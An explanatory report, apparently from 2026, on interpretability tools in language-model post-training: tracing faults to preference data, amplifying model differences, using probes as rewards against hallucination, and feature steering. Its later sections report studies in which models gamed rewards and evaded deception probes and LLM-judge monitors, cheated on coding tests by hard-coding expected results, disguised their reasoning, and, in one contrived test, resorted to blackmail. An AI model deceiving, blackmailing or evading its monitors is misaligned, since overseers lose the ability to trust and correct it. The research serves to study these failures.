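Training data attribution estimates which training examples caused a behaviour. A language model can also do this by reading the preference pairs and flagging those that reward harmful compliance. Earlier in 2026, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from Goodfire, compared this approach with probe-based attribution on a fault in the previous generation of Olmo.

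After DPO, OLMo 2 7B complied with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction. It refused every time it was asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor, but complied 95% of the time when the researchers added "no more than 50 words". For 150 such prompts, the researchers subtracted the average activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer to get a direction for the behaviour. They then did the same subtraction for the preferred and rejected answers in every training pair, and ranked the pairs by how closely the result matched that direction.

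Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and retraining cut the harmful behaviour by 63%, more than an LLM judge or a gradient-based method achieved. Swapping the labels on those pairs, so that the refusal became the preferred answer, cut it by 78% but slightly reduced the model's mathematics score. Twenty language models had written the answers in the dataset, and leaving out the four that contributed most to the behaviour cut it by 84%, the largest reduction. But when the researchers removed only a small number of pairs, the judge and the gradient-based method worked better than the probe.

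Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge, but the $30 excludes the cost of building the probe. To find their 150 prompts, Xiao and Aranguri started with 8,000 and sampled 100 answers per prompt from each of two models, both with and without the formatting instruction. A language model then graded all 3.2 million answers. The judge graded only about 756,000 answers to cover the dataset, so at the same price per answer, building the probe would have cost about $2,100. A developer who already has examples of the fault could skip most of this work, but for others the judge may well be cheaper, especially as each new fault needs a new probe.

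### Links, flattery and fish

Bhalla and colleagues had much less success with the narrower faults, all of which they tested on Llama-3.1-8B with 100 prompts each.

When users asked for resources on sensitive subjects, such as the stigma of unemployment, the preferred answers in Dolci often contained web addresses. After DPO the model produced many more web addresses, most of them invented, and the number of invented links rose from 37 to 412. The most effective fix was to remove the 9,732 pairs with a web address in the preferred answer, using an ordinary text search, but this still left 354 invented links, undoing only about 15% of the increase. Reward shaping left at least 399. Goodfire expects to need other methods to undo the rest, including rewriting some of the data and using features as rewards.

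General tests of sycophancy showed little change after DPO, but the model had begun to praise users who sent it profound-sounding nonsense about physics. Praise rose from 1.32 to 2.18 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the strongest reward shaping reduced it to 1.80. The researchers think Dolci contains too few flattering answers on other subjects for their methods to separate flattery from physics.

The preference data contained a group of requests for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. The preferred answers wrote the scene in detail and the rejected ones declined. A score for the typical ingredients of these stories rose from 3.26 to 3.87 after DPO. Removing pairs by keyword lowered the score only to 3.83, and removing the group that the features had identified gave a score of 3.91. The researchers then found a much larger group of the same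 stories in the data for supervised fine-tuning, the stage before DPO. The model had probably learned the genre at that stage, and the remaining preference pairs may have been enough to make it write such stories.

Of these three improvements, only the reduction in links was statistically significant. The researchers had a similar result with a fifth fault, recognising which benchmark a question comes from, which can make a model's test scores misleading. The rate of recognition rose from 8% to 25%, and their best attempt brought it down to 23%.

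Reward shaping worked better with plenty of data. When the researchers used it to encourage poetic language on about 6,400 creative-writing pairs, the model gained 40 points on a creative-writing test that uses Elo ratings, the system for ranking chess players, without getting worse at other tasks. A company that wants to give its assistant a particular personality might find this more useful than another filter.

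The case for predictive data debugging therefore rests more on finding faults than on fixing them. In its own account of the project, the Allen Institute for AI more or less admits that nobody there would have written a test for the fish stories (Ai2, 2026). It adds that the work depended on public access to the individual preference pairs, the intermediate models and the training recipes.

### The goblin test

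Bhalla and colleagues planted a known fault to check their methods. They rewrote about 5% of the fine-tuning answers and replaced about 5% of the preference pairs so that the good answers kept mentioning goblins. After training, the model brought up goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated questions. All four methods greatly reduced these mentions.

They repeated the test with cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence and a reluctance to take sides. Removing individual words was less reliable for these traits than for goblins, since no particular word makes an answer overconfident. The other three methods worked more consistently.

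Goodfire says that its tools could find the model's references to goblins as well as remove them. The experiment is better evidence that the tools can remove them, because the researchers already knew the trait and built the direction for it from answers written to display it. A search for unusually common words would also have found the goblin references. A planted fault is also easier to remove than a natural one, because it comes from a known set of examples and the model has no earlier habit to return to.

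### When removing the data makes no difference

In 2026, J Rosser, Dohun Lee, Josh Engels and Neel Nanda tested whether developers can remove a behaviour from Olmo 3 by finding and deleting the training examples that seem to cause it. They studied supervised fine-tuning instead of DPO and compared four ways of ranking the examples: an LLM judge, a probe, a method based on changes in activations (partly inspired by Goodfire's), and influence functions.

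They first checked that the methods worked on a problem with a known source. Training on a mix of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations made the model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions 18.72% of the time. They then used each method to select 6,000 examples to remove before retraining.

| Method | Bad examples removed (of 6,000) | Misaligned answers after retraining |
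|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| Influence functions | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation method | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 0% |

The judge, the only black-box method of the four, performed best by a wide margin. It was also the most expensive to run, followed by influence functions, but retraining cost more than scoring with any of the methods.

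The team then turned to ordinary assistant habits, such as presenting both sides of an argument, telling upset users that their feelings are valid, and using bold text. They trained on about 25,000 examples, removed the 10% or 25% that ranked highest for a habit, and trained again. For most habits, no method clearly did better than deleting the same number of examples at random. Even after they stripped every bold marker from the training data, the model used bold as often as before. (One reader who tried to repeat this experiment did see an effect from removing bold in the right examples, so that result is less certain.)

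Refusal was the exception. Removing the highest-ranked examples made the model refuse less, and adding them to training that otherwise used only coding problems made a model refuse more.

The other habits appeared even in models trained only on coding or reasoning problems. The team's best guess is that the model had already learned how an assistant behaves from mid-training, an earlier stage that included a lot of assistant-style text. Almost any fine-tuning examples would then bring out the whole character, including its heavy use of bold text. However, the habit of validating feelings did seem to come from fine-tuning, and the team couldn't filter it out either.

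### Why both results can be right

Refusal is the only behaviour that both teams studied closely, and both changed it by removing a fairly small share of the data. The teams had different aims in the rest of their work.

DPO trains on the difference between two answers. If both share a trait, such as bold text, that trait has little effect, so a developer can concentrate on pairs where only one answer has it. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates whole answers, and thousands of them may have the same tone, so deleting the worst 10% still leaves many to imitate.

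Bhalla and colleagues at Goodfire also set themselves an easier target than Rosser and colleagues did. They counted a formatting habit as fixed when it returned to its level before DPO, even if the model already used a lot of bold text then. Rosser and colleagues were trying to remove habits that may have come from an earlier stage than the data they were filtering. Goodfire had the same difficulty with the fish stories, and its filters failed too.

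The negative result is less conclusive because the two studies differed in scale. Rosser and colleagues used 1% of Olmo's fine-tuning data and trained a small set of added weights, whereas Bhalla and colleagues used the full preference dataset. A habit that takes millions of examples to learn might be easier to trace in a full-sized run, but it could just as easily be spread over more of the data, which would make it harder to trace.

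Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran into the same problem with Gemini 3 Flash. After fine-tuning, the model often doubted that the year was 2026, and in a contrived test it sometimes resorted to blackmail. To investigate, the team took 10,000 prompts from Olmo's data and trained the model on answers from different "teacher" models. Both traits persisted when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when the team used the answers Olmo's developers had used, which came from other companies' models.

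The researchers then changed only the answers to the 734 prompts where either answer mentioned a date. When these answers came from Olmo's data and the rest from Gemini, the doubts about the date went away, but they remained when the researchers dropped the 734 prompts instead. Blackmail followed the same pattern with 540 prompts that involved role play. For a developer, replacing the suspect answers is therefore better than deleting them, because after deletion the model still learns similar behaviour from the remaining data.

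This also explains why attribution methods can fail even if their calculations are accurate. Most estimate the effect of removing a few examples. If any large part of the dataset is enough to produce a trait, the correct estimate for each example is close to zero, so ranking the examples is of little use.

Another possible cause is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's answers even though they are unrelated to the trait. Google DeepMind's team doubts that this explains its results, because subliminal learning normally requires both models to start from the same weights, and these two did not. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concludes that attribution can't reliably remove subliminal learning. Deleting individual tokens worked much better than deleting whole examples. The best way to choose the tokens was to find where models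 with different traits would continue the text differently. Influence functions worked slightly less well.

### Exaggerating what training has changed

Developers can also look for unwanted behaviour in the model itself, without asking which examples caused it. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), Santiago Aranguri and Tom McGrath compare a model before and after training and exaggerate the difference. A model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. The amplified score is

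amplified = after + α × (after − before)

Suppose training raises the score of a harmful token from −4 to −3, and the only alternative has a score of 0. The probability of the harmful token rises from about 1.8% to 4.7%, which is easy to overlook. With α = 3, the token's amplified score is −3 + 3 × 1 = 0, so its probability is 50%.

Aranguri and McGrath fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. The model gave a harmful answer to an unrelated question about once in 10,000 attempts, or about once in 30 with amplification. They also tried amplification on OLMo 2 1B during reinforcement learning. By the end of training, the model complied with a certain harmful request once in 100 attempts. After 5% of the training, it refused all 50,000 times, but the amplified version complied once in 25. A developer could therefore stop a bad run early and save most of its cost.

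That second result comes from a single prompt, about a birthday party, and many of the "harmful" answers were merely rude. Amplification also exaggerates how common a behaviour is, so developers would have to measure the real rate separately. But the method is simple, takes little compute and needs only the two models' output scores, so it is a black-box alternative to Goodfire's feature-based tools. Unlike those tools, it can't identify the preference pairs responsible, and it will miss the fish stories unless someone prompts the model for one.

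## Rewarding a model with its own internal signals to cut hallucinations

Filtering removed only a few of the invented links that Llama had learned from Dolci. Reinforcement learning can also reduce hallucinations, and it doesn't require developers to find the data responsible, but it does require a way to tell true statements from false ones. A program can check a sum with almost no compute, but checking a claim about a medieval bishop takes a person, or a language model with a search engine, and a training run needs millions of checks.

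In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes for most of this work. They call the method reinforcement learning from feature rewards, and McGrath presents it as an early example of intentional design. It relies on earlier findings that a model's activations often indicate when a claim is false, even if the model states it confidently. Goodfire's own account of the project, also titled *Features as Rewards*, suggests why a model might not act on this information. Post-training may reward fluent, confident answers, or the model may check facts in a part of the network that has little influence on what it writes.

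### How the probes supply the reward

The researchers trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion weights, on about 20,000 questions about law, medicine, history and other subjects. They asked for detailed answers, and a typical one contained about 64 claims that someone could check. Training repeats these steps:

1. Gemma answers a batch of questions. A frozen copy of the original Gemma, whose weights never change, processes the same text and supplies the activations for the probes.
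2. One probe marks where each factual claim, such as a name, date or citation, begins and ends.
3. A second probe estimates how likely each claim is to be false, and flags those that score 0.7 or more.
4. In a separate prompt, Gemma reconsiders each flagged claim. It chooses to keep, retract or correct the claim and writes a short passage to that effect. It makes 32 attempts per claim.
5. Two more probes score these passages, again using the frozen copy's activations. One estimates the chance that a correction fixed the error, and the other the chance that a retraction withdrew the right thing.
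6. Training makes the passages that scored above the average for their claim more likely.

The frozen copy also acts as an ordinary LLM judge, and passages that it finds vague or unreadable earn nothing or a small penalty. Retracting is easier than correcting, because a model can admit doubt without knowing the right answer. The researchers therefore made retractions less rewarding:

reward for a retraction = 0.65 × (p − λ)

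Here p is the probe's score, and λ rises whenever retractions make up more than 40% of the passages. The researchers also keep p − λ between 0.1 and 0.95. If p is 0.9 and λ is 0.2, the retraction earns 0.455, whereas a correction with a probe score of only 0.6 earns 0.6. At first, Gemma favored retraction, the easier option. After 60 training steps, it properly retracted about half of the false claims that the probes caught but corrected fewer than 3% of them. After 360 steps, it retracted 36% and corrected 17%.

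Training rewards only the passages from step 4. It doesn't directly reward Gemma for getting a claim right the first time, so any improvement in its original answers is a side effect.

### Where the 58% comes from

The paper's main result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations on 999 new questions, as graded by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. Its detailed results show the reduction in false claims per answer.

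| Stage | False claims per answer | Reduction, as a share of the original 17.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained Gemma, without monitoring | 15.8 | 10 points |
| With corrections and retractions placed in the text | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After subtracting the errors they resolve | 7.4 | 13 points |

The largest part of the reduction in hallucinations comes from inserting corrections while Gemma is still writing the answer. Gemma then continues from the corrected text, so it doesn't build further claims on the error, and having its own corrections in the text seems to make it less error-prone in general. It also makes slightly fewer claims, about 59 per answer instead of 64.

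The last 13 points are a net figure. The probes catch about 5.4 of the 9.6 remaining false claims. Gemma corrects 22% of those caught, properly retracts 36% and mishandles 42%, so it resolves 3.1 claims, though a retraction only warns readers about an error without giving them the right answer. The probes also flag about 0.9 true claims per answer, which Gemma then wrongly corrects or retracts, so the net gain is 2.2 claims.

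### What the training itself achieved

The probes monitor answers during use as well as during training, so the 58% reflects both a better model and a monitoring system. The setups below combine the two in different ways, which helps separate their effects. All but the first use the probes to flag claims during use.

| Setup | Reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Trained model without monitoring | 10% |
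| Trained model, corrections recorded separately | 31% |
| Original model, corrections placed in the text | 31% |
| Trained model, corrections placed in the text | 57% |
| The same, choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction | 58% |

The two 31% results show how much the monitoring system can do by itself. In the first, the researchers leave the answer unchanged and count an error as resolved if Gemma's separate note about it is right. A developer could get the same reduction without reinforcement learning by attaching the probes to the original Gemma and letting it interrupt itself. According to Goodfire, inserting the original model's corrections into the text prevents 24.9% of the hallucinations, even though most of them don't fix the error they address.

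Training is still worthwhile for a developer who uses the whole system, since it raises the reduction in hallucinations from 31% to 57%. Choosing among 32 attempts adds only about one more percentage point. It would take about 36,000 extra tokens per answer, given roughly six flagged claims and 180 tokens per attempt. That is several times the length of the answer itself, so few customers would want to pay for it.

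When Goodfire announced its February funding round, it wrote that it had "reduced hallucinations in an LLM by half using interpretability-informed training". The complete system reduces them by slightly more than half, but Goodfire didn't mention in the announcement that this requires monitoring the model during use. Without monitoring, the trained weights reduce hallucinations by 10%.

Training also made Gemma abandon true claims too easily. When the probes wrongly flagged a true claim, the original model kept it more than a third of the time, but the trained model almost never did, because the rewards give nothing for keeping a claim. In effect, the trained model follows the probe's flag instead of assessing the claim itself, so false alarms do more harm than before.

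In about 3% of answers, a mistaken intervention disrupted the rest of the text. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real court case, Gemma first corrected a false detail. It later wrote that it had never heard of the case, then kept alternating between discussing it and retracting what it had just written. Prasad and colleagues think a more capable model, trained with corrections already in its answers, would avoid this.

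### Simpler ways to use the same information

Gemma could also judge its own corrections without probes, by writing a score from 1 to 10. To compare the two approaches, the researchers had the original model write up to 256 corrections or retractions for each flagged claim. A single attempt resolved 17% of the false claims that the probes caught. Using the probes to choose among 256 attempts raised this to 34%, while using Gemma's written scores raised it only to 22%. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's written scores made the model hallucinate more, but the researchers found that experiment too expensive to repeat.

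This suggests that the activations contain information that Gemma can't express when prompted. However, the probes were trained on hundreds of thousands of Gemini's grades, while Gemma had only a prompt. A fairer comparison would be with a copy of Gemma fine-tuned on the same grades to score corrections, which the paper doesn't test.

The researchers also tried ordinary fine-tuning on the labeled data collected to train the reward probes. With the same monitoring and corrections placed in the text, the fine-tuned model reduced hallucinations by 39%, compared with 31% for the original model and 57% after reinforcement learning. Without monitoring, it hallucinated as often as before. This is the best evidence that using probes as rewards achieves something that a simpler use of the labels doesn't, although the fine-tuning result comes from a single run.

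### Effects on other abilities

Training seems to have done little damage to the model's other abilities. Its scores on nine of ten standard tests changed by one point or less, and its score on the tenth, a test of general knowledge called MMLU, fell by two points. The table shows the four tests for which the paper also gives Google's published score.

| Test | Google's score | Before training | After training |
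|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 71.9 | 69.2 | 67.2 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 85.7 | 55.4 | 55.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 83.8 | 23.3 | 23.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.4 | 72.3 | 73.0 |

The scores from before training are often far below Google's, which the researchers attribute to possible differences in prompting and in how the software extracts and marks answers. A test that gives Gemma 23% on MATH instead of 84% could miss real damage to its mathematical ability, so these results are weaker than they look. Gemini also compared 999 pairs of answers from before and after training and chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time, which suggests that writing quality stayed about the same.

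### What the probes save

Scoring the passages with probes for the first 300 training steps took 12.43 hours on 128 chips and cost $3,818. Gemini's web search costs $35 per thousand requests, so using Gemini as the reward would have cost at least

32,768 passages per step × 300 steps × $0.035 = $344,064

This is the basis for the paper's claim that a reward costs about 90 times less with probes. The estimate counts only Gemini's search fee, so the real gap could be wider. But Gemini's grades might be accurate enough to train the model in fewer steps, which would offset some of the extra cost. The researchers didn't train a model on those grades, so this is untested.

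The calculation also leaves out the cost of training the probes, which needed labels from Gemini. Gemini labelled 4.97 million claims as supported, unsupported or unclear, checking each one twice in batches of ten. It then graded 513,824 corrections and 145,515 retractions. At 3.5 cents a request, the search fees would be about $35,000 for the claims and $23,000 for the grades.

Training with Gemini as the reward would also require some way of finding false claims, so it is fair to exclude the $35,000 from the comparison. With the other $23,000 included, the probes cost about $27,000, roughly a thirteenth as much as Gemini. The advantage grows if a developer reuses the probes. Prasad and colleagues repeated their training with three random seeds. At these prices, the rewards for three runs of 300 steps would cost about $35,000 with probes and over $1 million with Gemini.

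The savings depend on having an expensive grader to imitate. In tasks where a program can check the answer, probes have little to offer.

### The danger of training against a probe

Using interpretability tools in training has a bad reputation among people who work on AI safety. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) quotes two well-known critics, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Zvi Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz calls the practice "the most forbidden technique". Suppose a probe catches 90% of a model's lies, and training penalises those lies. The model can increase its reward by lying less, or by telling more of the kinds of lies that the probe misses. In the second case, the developer ends up with a dishonest model and a probe that no longer gives any warning.

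A model can evade a probe by representing the same text differently, so that the activations no longer match the pattern the probe learned, or by writing different text that the probe misclassifies. Training the model can't change how Goodfire's frozen copy represents the same text, so using the copy prevents the first kind of evasion but not the second.

The results suggest that Gemma mostly learned the intended behaviour. The share of caught errors that Gemma resolved in one attempt rose from 17% to 52%, as graded by Gemini, which wasn't used for scoring during training. This figure wouldn't have risen so much if Gemma had only learned to fool the reward probes. But Gemini supplied the labels for those probes, so Gemma may have learned some of Gemini's mistakes. The researchers checked over 500 examples by hand to guard against this.

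The probes also continued to work on the trained model. The monitoring probes caught 62% of false claims before training and 61% afterwards, but this is weak evidence because training never rewarded Gemma for avoiding those two probes. The reward probes are a better test, and selecting corrections with them worked equally well on the trained model's activations and the frozen copy's. But they added less after training. Using them to select the best of 32 attempts raised the share of errors resolved from 17% to 31% before training, and only from 52% to 55% afterwards. Training may already have produced most of the improvement the probes could provide.

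In Goodfire's essay on intentional design, McGrath also suggests that developers use tools that need little compute, such as SAEs, during training and save slower, more powerful ones for a thorough check before release. The slower tools include activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. McGrath describes the proposal as a hypothetical solution that needs extensive testing. If the tools rely on similar assumptions about how models represent concepts, the same change in the model could make all of them fail.

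### Independent tests

Other researchers have had mixed results from training with probes. According to *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), Papadatos and Freedman made language models less sycophantic in 2024 by penalising a probe's predictions, but later work found that models can learn to evade detection.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied what decides between these outcomes. They trained a probe to detect lies and used it to help label pairs of honest and deceptive answers. An honest answer was worth 1 point, a lie that the probe caught −1, and a lie that it missed 2. If the probe catches a share p of lies, the average lie is worth

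2 × (1 − p) − 1 × p = 2 − 3p

This is less than 1 whenever p is above one third, so a probe that catches half of all lies would make honesty the better policy, unless the model learns which lies the probe misses. Some models learned this during reinforcement learning and ended up lying more than 85% of the time. Others became honest, either because the probe caught enough lies or because a strong penalty kept them close to their starting point. With DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answers and gives the model less room to explore, models lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates.

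This result weakens the case for the frozen copy, because Cundy and Gleave's probe also used only the original model's activations. The models must have evaded it through what they wrote. However, Cundy and Gleave deliberately rewarded an undetected lie more than the truth, whereas in Goodfire's setup a false correction earns a high reward only if the probe makes a mistake.

*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic setting, in which a model could cheat on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. Some models changed their activations to avoid the deception probe, and others justified the cheating to make it look legitimate. According to Mohammad Taufeeque, combining the probe's penalty with a strong enough penalty for drifting from the original model can suppress both behaviours.

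In November 2026, Wong, Engels and Nanda published the closest test of Goodfire's application, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write short biographies. The reward favoured detail as well as accuracy, so the model learned to invent facts. Penalising answers that a probe flagged didn't help. An improved version, which dropped flagged answers from training instead, reduced the problem by only 9%. The best LLM judge reduced it by 86%, enough to eliminate the effect of the flawed reward. A weaker judge with a stricter threshold also failed.

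Wong and colleagues ran their probes on the model as it trained, not on a frozen copy as Goodfire did, but their programming experiments suggest that this explains only part of the difference between the two results. In those experiments, the model first learned to cheat in ways the probe would have missed even on the original model's activations, and it changed its own activations only after cheating had become common. Running the probe on a frozen copy would therefore not have prevented the cheating.

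The choice of training data for the probe may matter more. The biography probe was trained on other kinds of text. It caught 68% of the bad examples in its training data but only about 30% of the hallucinated answers that appeared during the run. Goodfire trained its probes on Gemma's own answers to the same kinds of questions. In the programming experiments, too, probes trained on examples of the actual cheating suppressed it, though the model's activations still shifted in new runs.

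A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time and made their errors at random. These controlled cheating as well as or better than real monitors with similar or higher accuracy, because random errors leave no pattern for the model to exploit. One LLM judge was less likely to notice cheating when an answer ended with an explanation of the code, and under that judge the share of cheating answers with such explanations rose from 5% to 29%.

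Written reasoning poses a similar problem. According to Cundy and Gleave, when Bowen Baker and colleagues penalised a model for reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat, the model changed its reasoning to avoid triggering the monitor.

Wong and colleagues also found evidence that testing a model with a different tool from the one used in training may be unreliable. When a model learned to evade one LLM judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. The judges were all language models with the same prompt, so interpretability tools that work in different ways might be harder to evade.

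A developer can catch hallucinations without relying on such tools by fact-checking the model's claims. Having Gemini check all the claims in Goodfire's 999 test answers twice would cost about $500 in search fees, so a developer could afford to do it several times during a training run. But a search engine can't check whether a model is being honest about its intentions, so a developer who trained against a deception probe might not find out that the model had learned to evade it.

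## Steering models through their internal features

A developer who knows how a model represents a concept can also change the model's behaviour directly, without retraining it. Steering usually means adding the concept's direction to the activations while the model runs:

h_new = h + α × v

Here h is the list of activations at one token in a chosen layer, v is the direction, and α is the steering strength. A negative α suppresses the concept. The weights stay the same, so the developer can turn the effect up, down or off for each customer. Steering is worth using only if it achieves something that a sentence in the prompt doesn't.

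### Finding a direction and choosing a strength

Bhalla and colleagues found their refusal direction with the simplest method, difference in means. The developer takes the average activations on texts that express the concept and subtracts the average on texts that don't. If a toy model's two activations average (3, 1) on flattering answers and (1, 1) on plain ones, v is (2, 0). Steering an activation of (1, 4) with α = 0.5 then gives (2, 4). Developers can also train v to make the desired text more likely, or take it from an SAE.

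The averages also pick up anything else that differs between the two sets. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) built training sets in which about 90% of the examples came from one cluster of topics. Steering with an average-based direction became 46% less effective, because the direction mostly pointed towards the topic. Their method, which removes the parts of a direction along which other concepts also vary, became only 12% less effective.

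A larger steering strength α has more effect but produces worse text. Suppose someone steers a model towards bridges in its last layer, and each unit of α adds one point to the raw score of "bridge". Before steering, the only options after "We walked across the" are "park", which scores 3, and "bridge", which scores 2. After "We walked across", the only options are "the", which scores 6, and "bridge", which scores 0. With an α of 2, "bridge" scores highest only after "We walked across the". With an α of 7, it also scores highest after "We walked across", which favors the ungrammatical "We walked across bridge".

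| α | Chance of "bridge" after "We walked across the" | Chance of "bridge" after "We walked across" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 73% | 2% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 88% |

At a steering strength of 2, the model usually writes a normal sentence about a bridge. At 8, it usually writes "We walked across bridge", because steering pushes equally hard at every token, whether or not the concept fits there. Real models fail in much the same way. *Mind the Coherence Gap* describes a Llama model that was steered towards creativity and asked for a story about a magical forest. Its answer began "Ideas ideas magical ideas forest ideas creative spark ideas".

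Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested the effects of steering Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, held up fairly well at steering strengths between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range.

### From Golden Gate Claude to Ember

Steering first reached the public in 2024 through a playful demonstration by Anthropic. For 24 hours, anyone could talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which Anthropic had turned up a feature that became active at mentions or pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model recommended spending $10 on driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and it wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge. Anthropic stressed that it had neither told the model to play a part nor fine-tuned it. The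 demonstration was good evidence that the feature influenced what the model wrote, but it didn't show commercial demand for steering, since a short prompt can also make a model talk about bridges.

Goodfire tried to turn the technique into a product. In *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* (November 2024), Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, argued that prompts are too imprecise, because a developer can ask for a concise answer but can't easily ask for one that is 20% more concise. A company with ten customer segments could adjust a few features for each segment instead of maintaining ten prompts. Ho also wrote that customers would rather rewrite prompts and move quickly to newer models than invest in fine-tuning. That preference could discourage steering too, because a new model needs new steering directions and usually a new SAE.

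A month later, Goodfire released Ember, a paid service that gave developers access to the internals of two Llama models hosted on its servers. Developers could look up features and change them themselves, or describe the behaviour they wanted and have a tool called Auto Steer choose the features and strengths. They could also steer conditionally, for example by turning up a refusal feature only when the model detected an attempt to bypass its safety training.

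Goodfire named Rakuten, Apollo Research and Haize Labs among the early users but did not say what each of them did. It listed three uses: raising scores on safety tests by activating relevant features, extracting scientific knowledge from specialised models, and studying how a model handles personal information. Only the first clearly involves steering. By April 2025 Goodfire was describing Ember as a general interpretability platform. In February 2026, two months before launching Silico, it announced that it had deprecated its SAE demonstration interface and API.

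*Mind the Coherence Gap* suggests one reason why Auto Steer might have struggled to find buyers. This week-long project from January 2025 compared Auto Steer with a plain instruction on ten goals, such as "be professional", with 30 prompts for each. An LLM judge scored the answers from 1 to 5. Auto Steer made them about 0.6 points less coherent and had less effect on behaviour than the instruction. Using both had the largest effect, about 0.4 points more, but the text was still less coherent. The test was small, and Goodfire later updated the tool.

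### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a much larger comparison published the same month, tested steering, prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts taken from the labels of SAE features. It used two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and steered each at two layers. Potts, who defended interpretability's record at the Goodfire and Anthropic meeting, is a co-author.

For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that included it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary ones. Most of the steering methods learned their directions from these examples. The models then answered ten everyday instructions per concept at 14 steering strengths. The researchers used five of the instructions to choose the best strength and the other five to score it.

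An LLM judge gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer with 2, 2 and 1 gets 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5, and an answer with any score of 0 gets 0 overall.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Average over all four settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.894 |
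| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.741 |
| LoRA (a small set of trained weights) | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.165 |
| Probe direction | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.098 |

Prompting worked best by a wide margin, and SAE features, the basis of Golden Gate Claude and Ember, ranked near the bottom. The comparison favored steering in one respect, because each steering method used the best of 14 strengths while prompting used a single prompt written by a language model. Probe directions did even worse than SAE features, although probes were among the best methods for detecting the same concepts. This is presumably because a model doesn't use every pattern that a probe can detect.

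The concepts tested in AxBench partly explain the SAEs' low scores. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises the benchmark for taking its concepts from SAE features, which are often very narrow and don't follow any organised scheme. Wu and colleagues, who created AxBench, say that the automatic labels favour individual words over broader ideas, which probably lowered the SAEs' scores.

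In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tried to test SAEs more fairly. They matched features to the tags people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", kept the best matches and chose a separate steering strength for each. On several of the forums, steering then scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. But prompting also improved with the simpler labels and stayed ahead. Jørgensen and Hansen note that the comparison may seem unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions. That objection matters if the aim is to learn about SAEs, but a customer has no reason to ignore an ability the model already has. They describe feature steering as "controlled" damage to the model, more useful for research than in production.

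### Why a well-labelled feature may not steer

Researchers can't reliably predict what turning up a feature will do from a label based on the texts that activate it. In its 2024 experiments on bias, Anthropic found that turning up a feature for discussions of gender bias raised the model's age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion changed answers about immigration by 21.6%, while the feature labeled as being about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. But turning up a feature for considering multiple perspectives reduced all nine kinds of social bias in one test without lowering the model's accuracy on it.

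In May 2026, Anthropic published a preliminary method for predicting which features will steer a model. One example involves two features that both respond to "green" and make green-related words more likely. Suppressing the first changes the model's answer about the colour of grass from green to red, but suppressing the second leaves the answer unchanged. The effects differ because the two features influence different later features. The first feeds into features for naming colours, including one for saying "green", while the second feeds into features for the hexadecimal colour codes used in web design. When the researchers asked for the code for green and suppressed the second feature, the model gave the code for blue.

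They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, where only one feature in each group steered the answer to a given prompt. They had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the features in each group. A score of 0 means the model always put the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
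| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and the later features it influences | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With the usual descriptions, Opus did only slightly better than guessing. Even at the best score, the right feature in a group of five ranks between second and third on average. A developer with five candidates would do better to steer with each one and look at the results. Prediction would save money when there are thousands of candidates, or when the behaviour is rare and expensive to test.

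### Learning from the prompt

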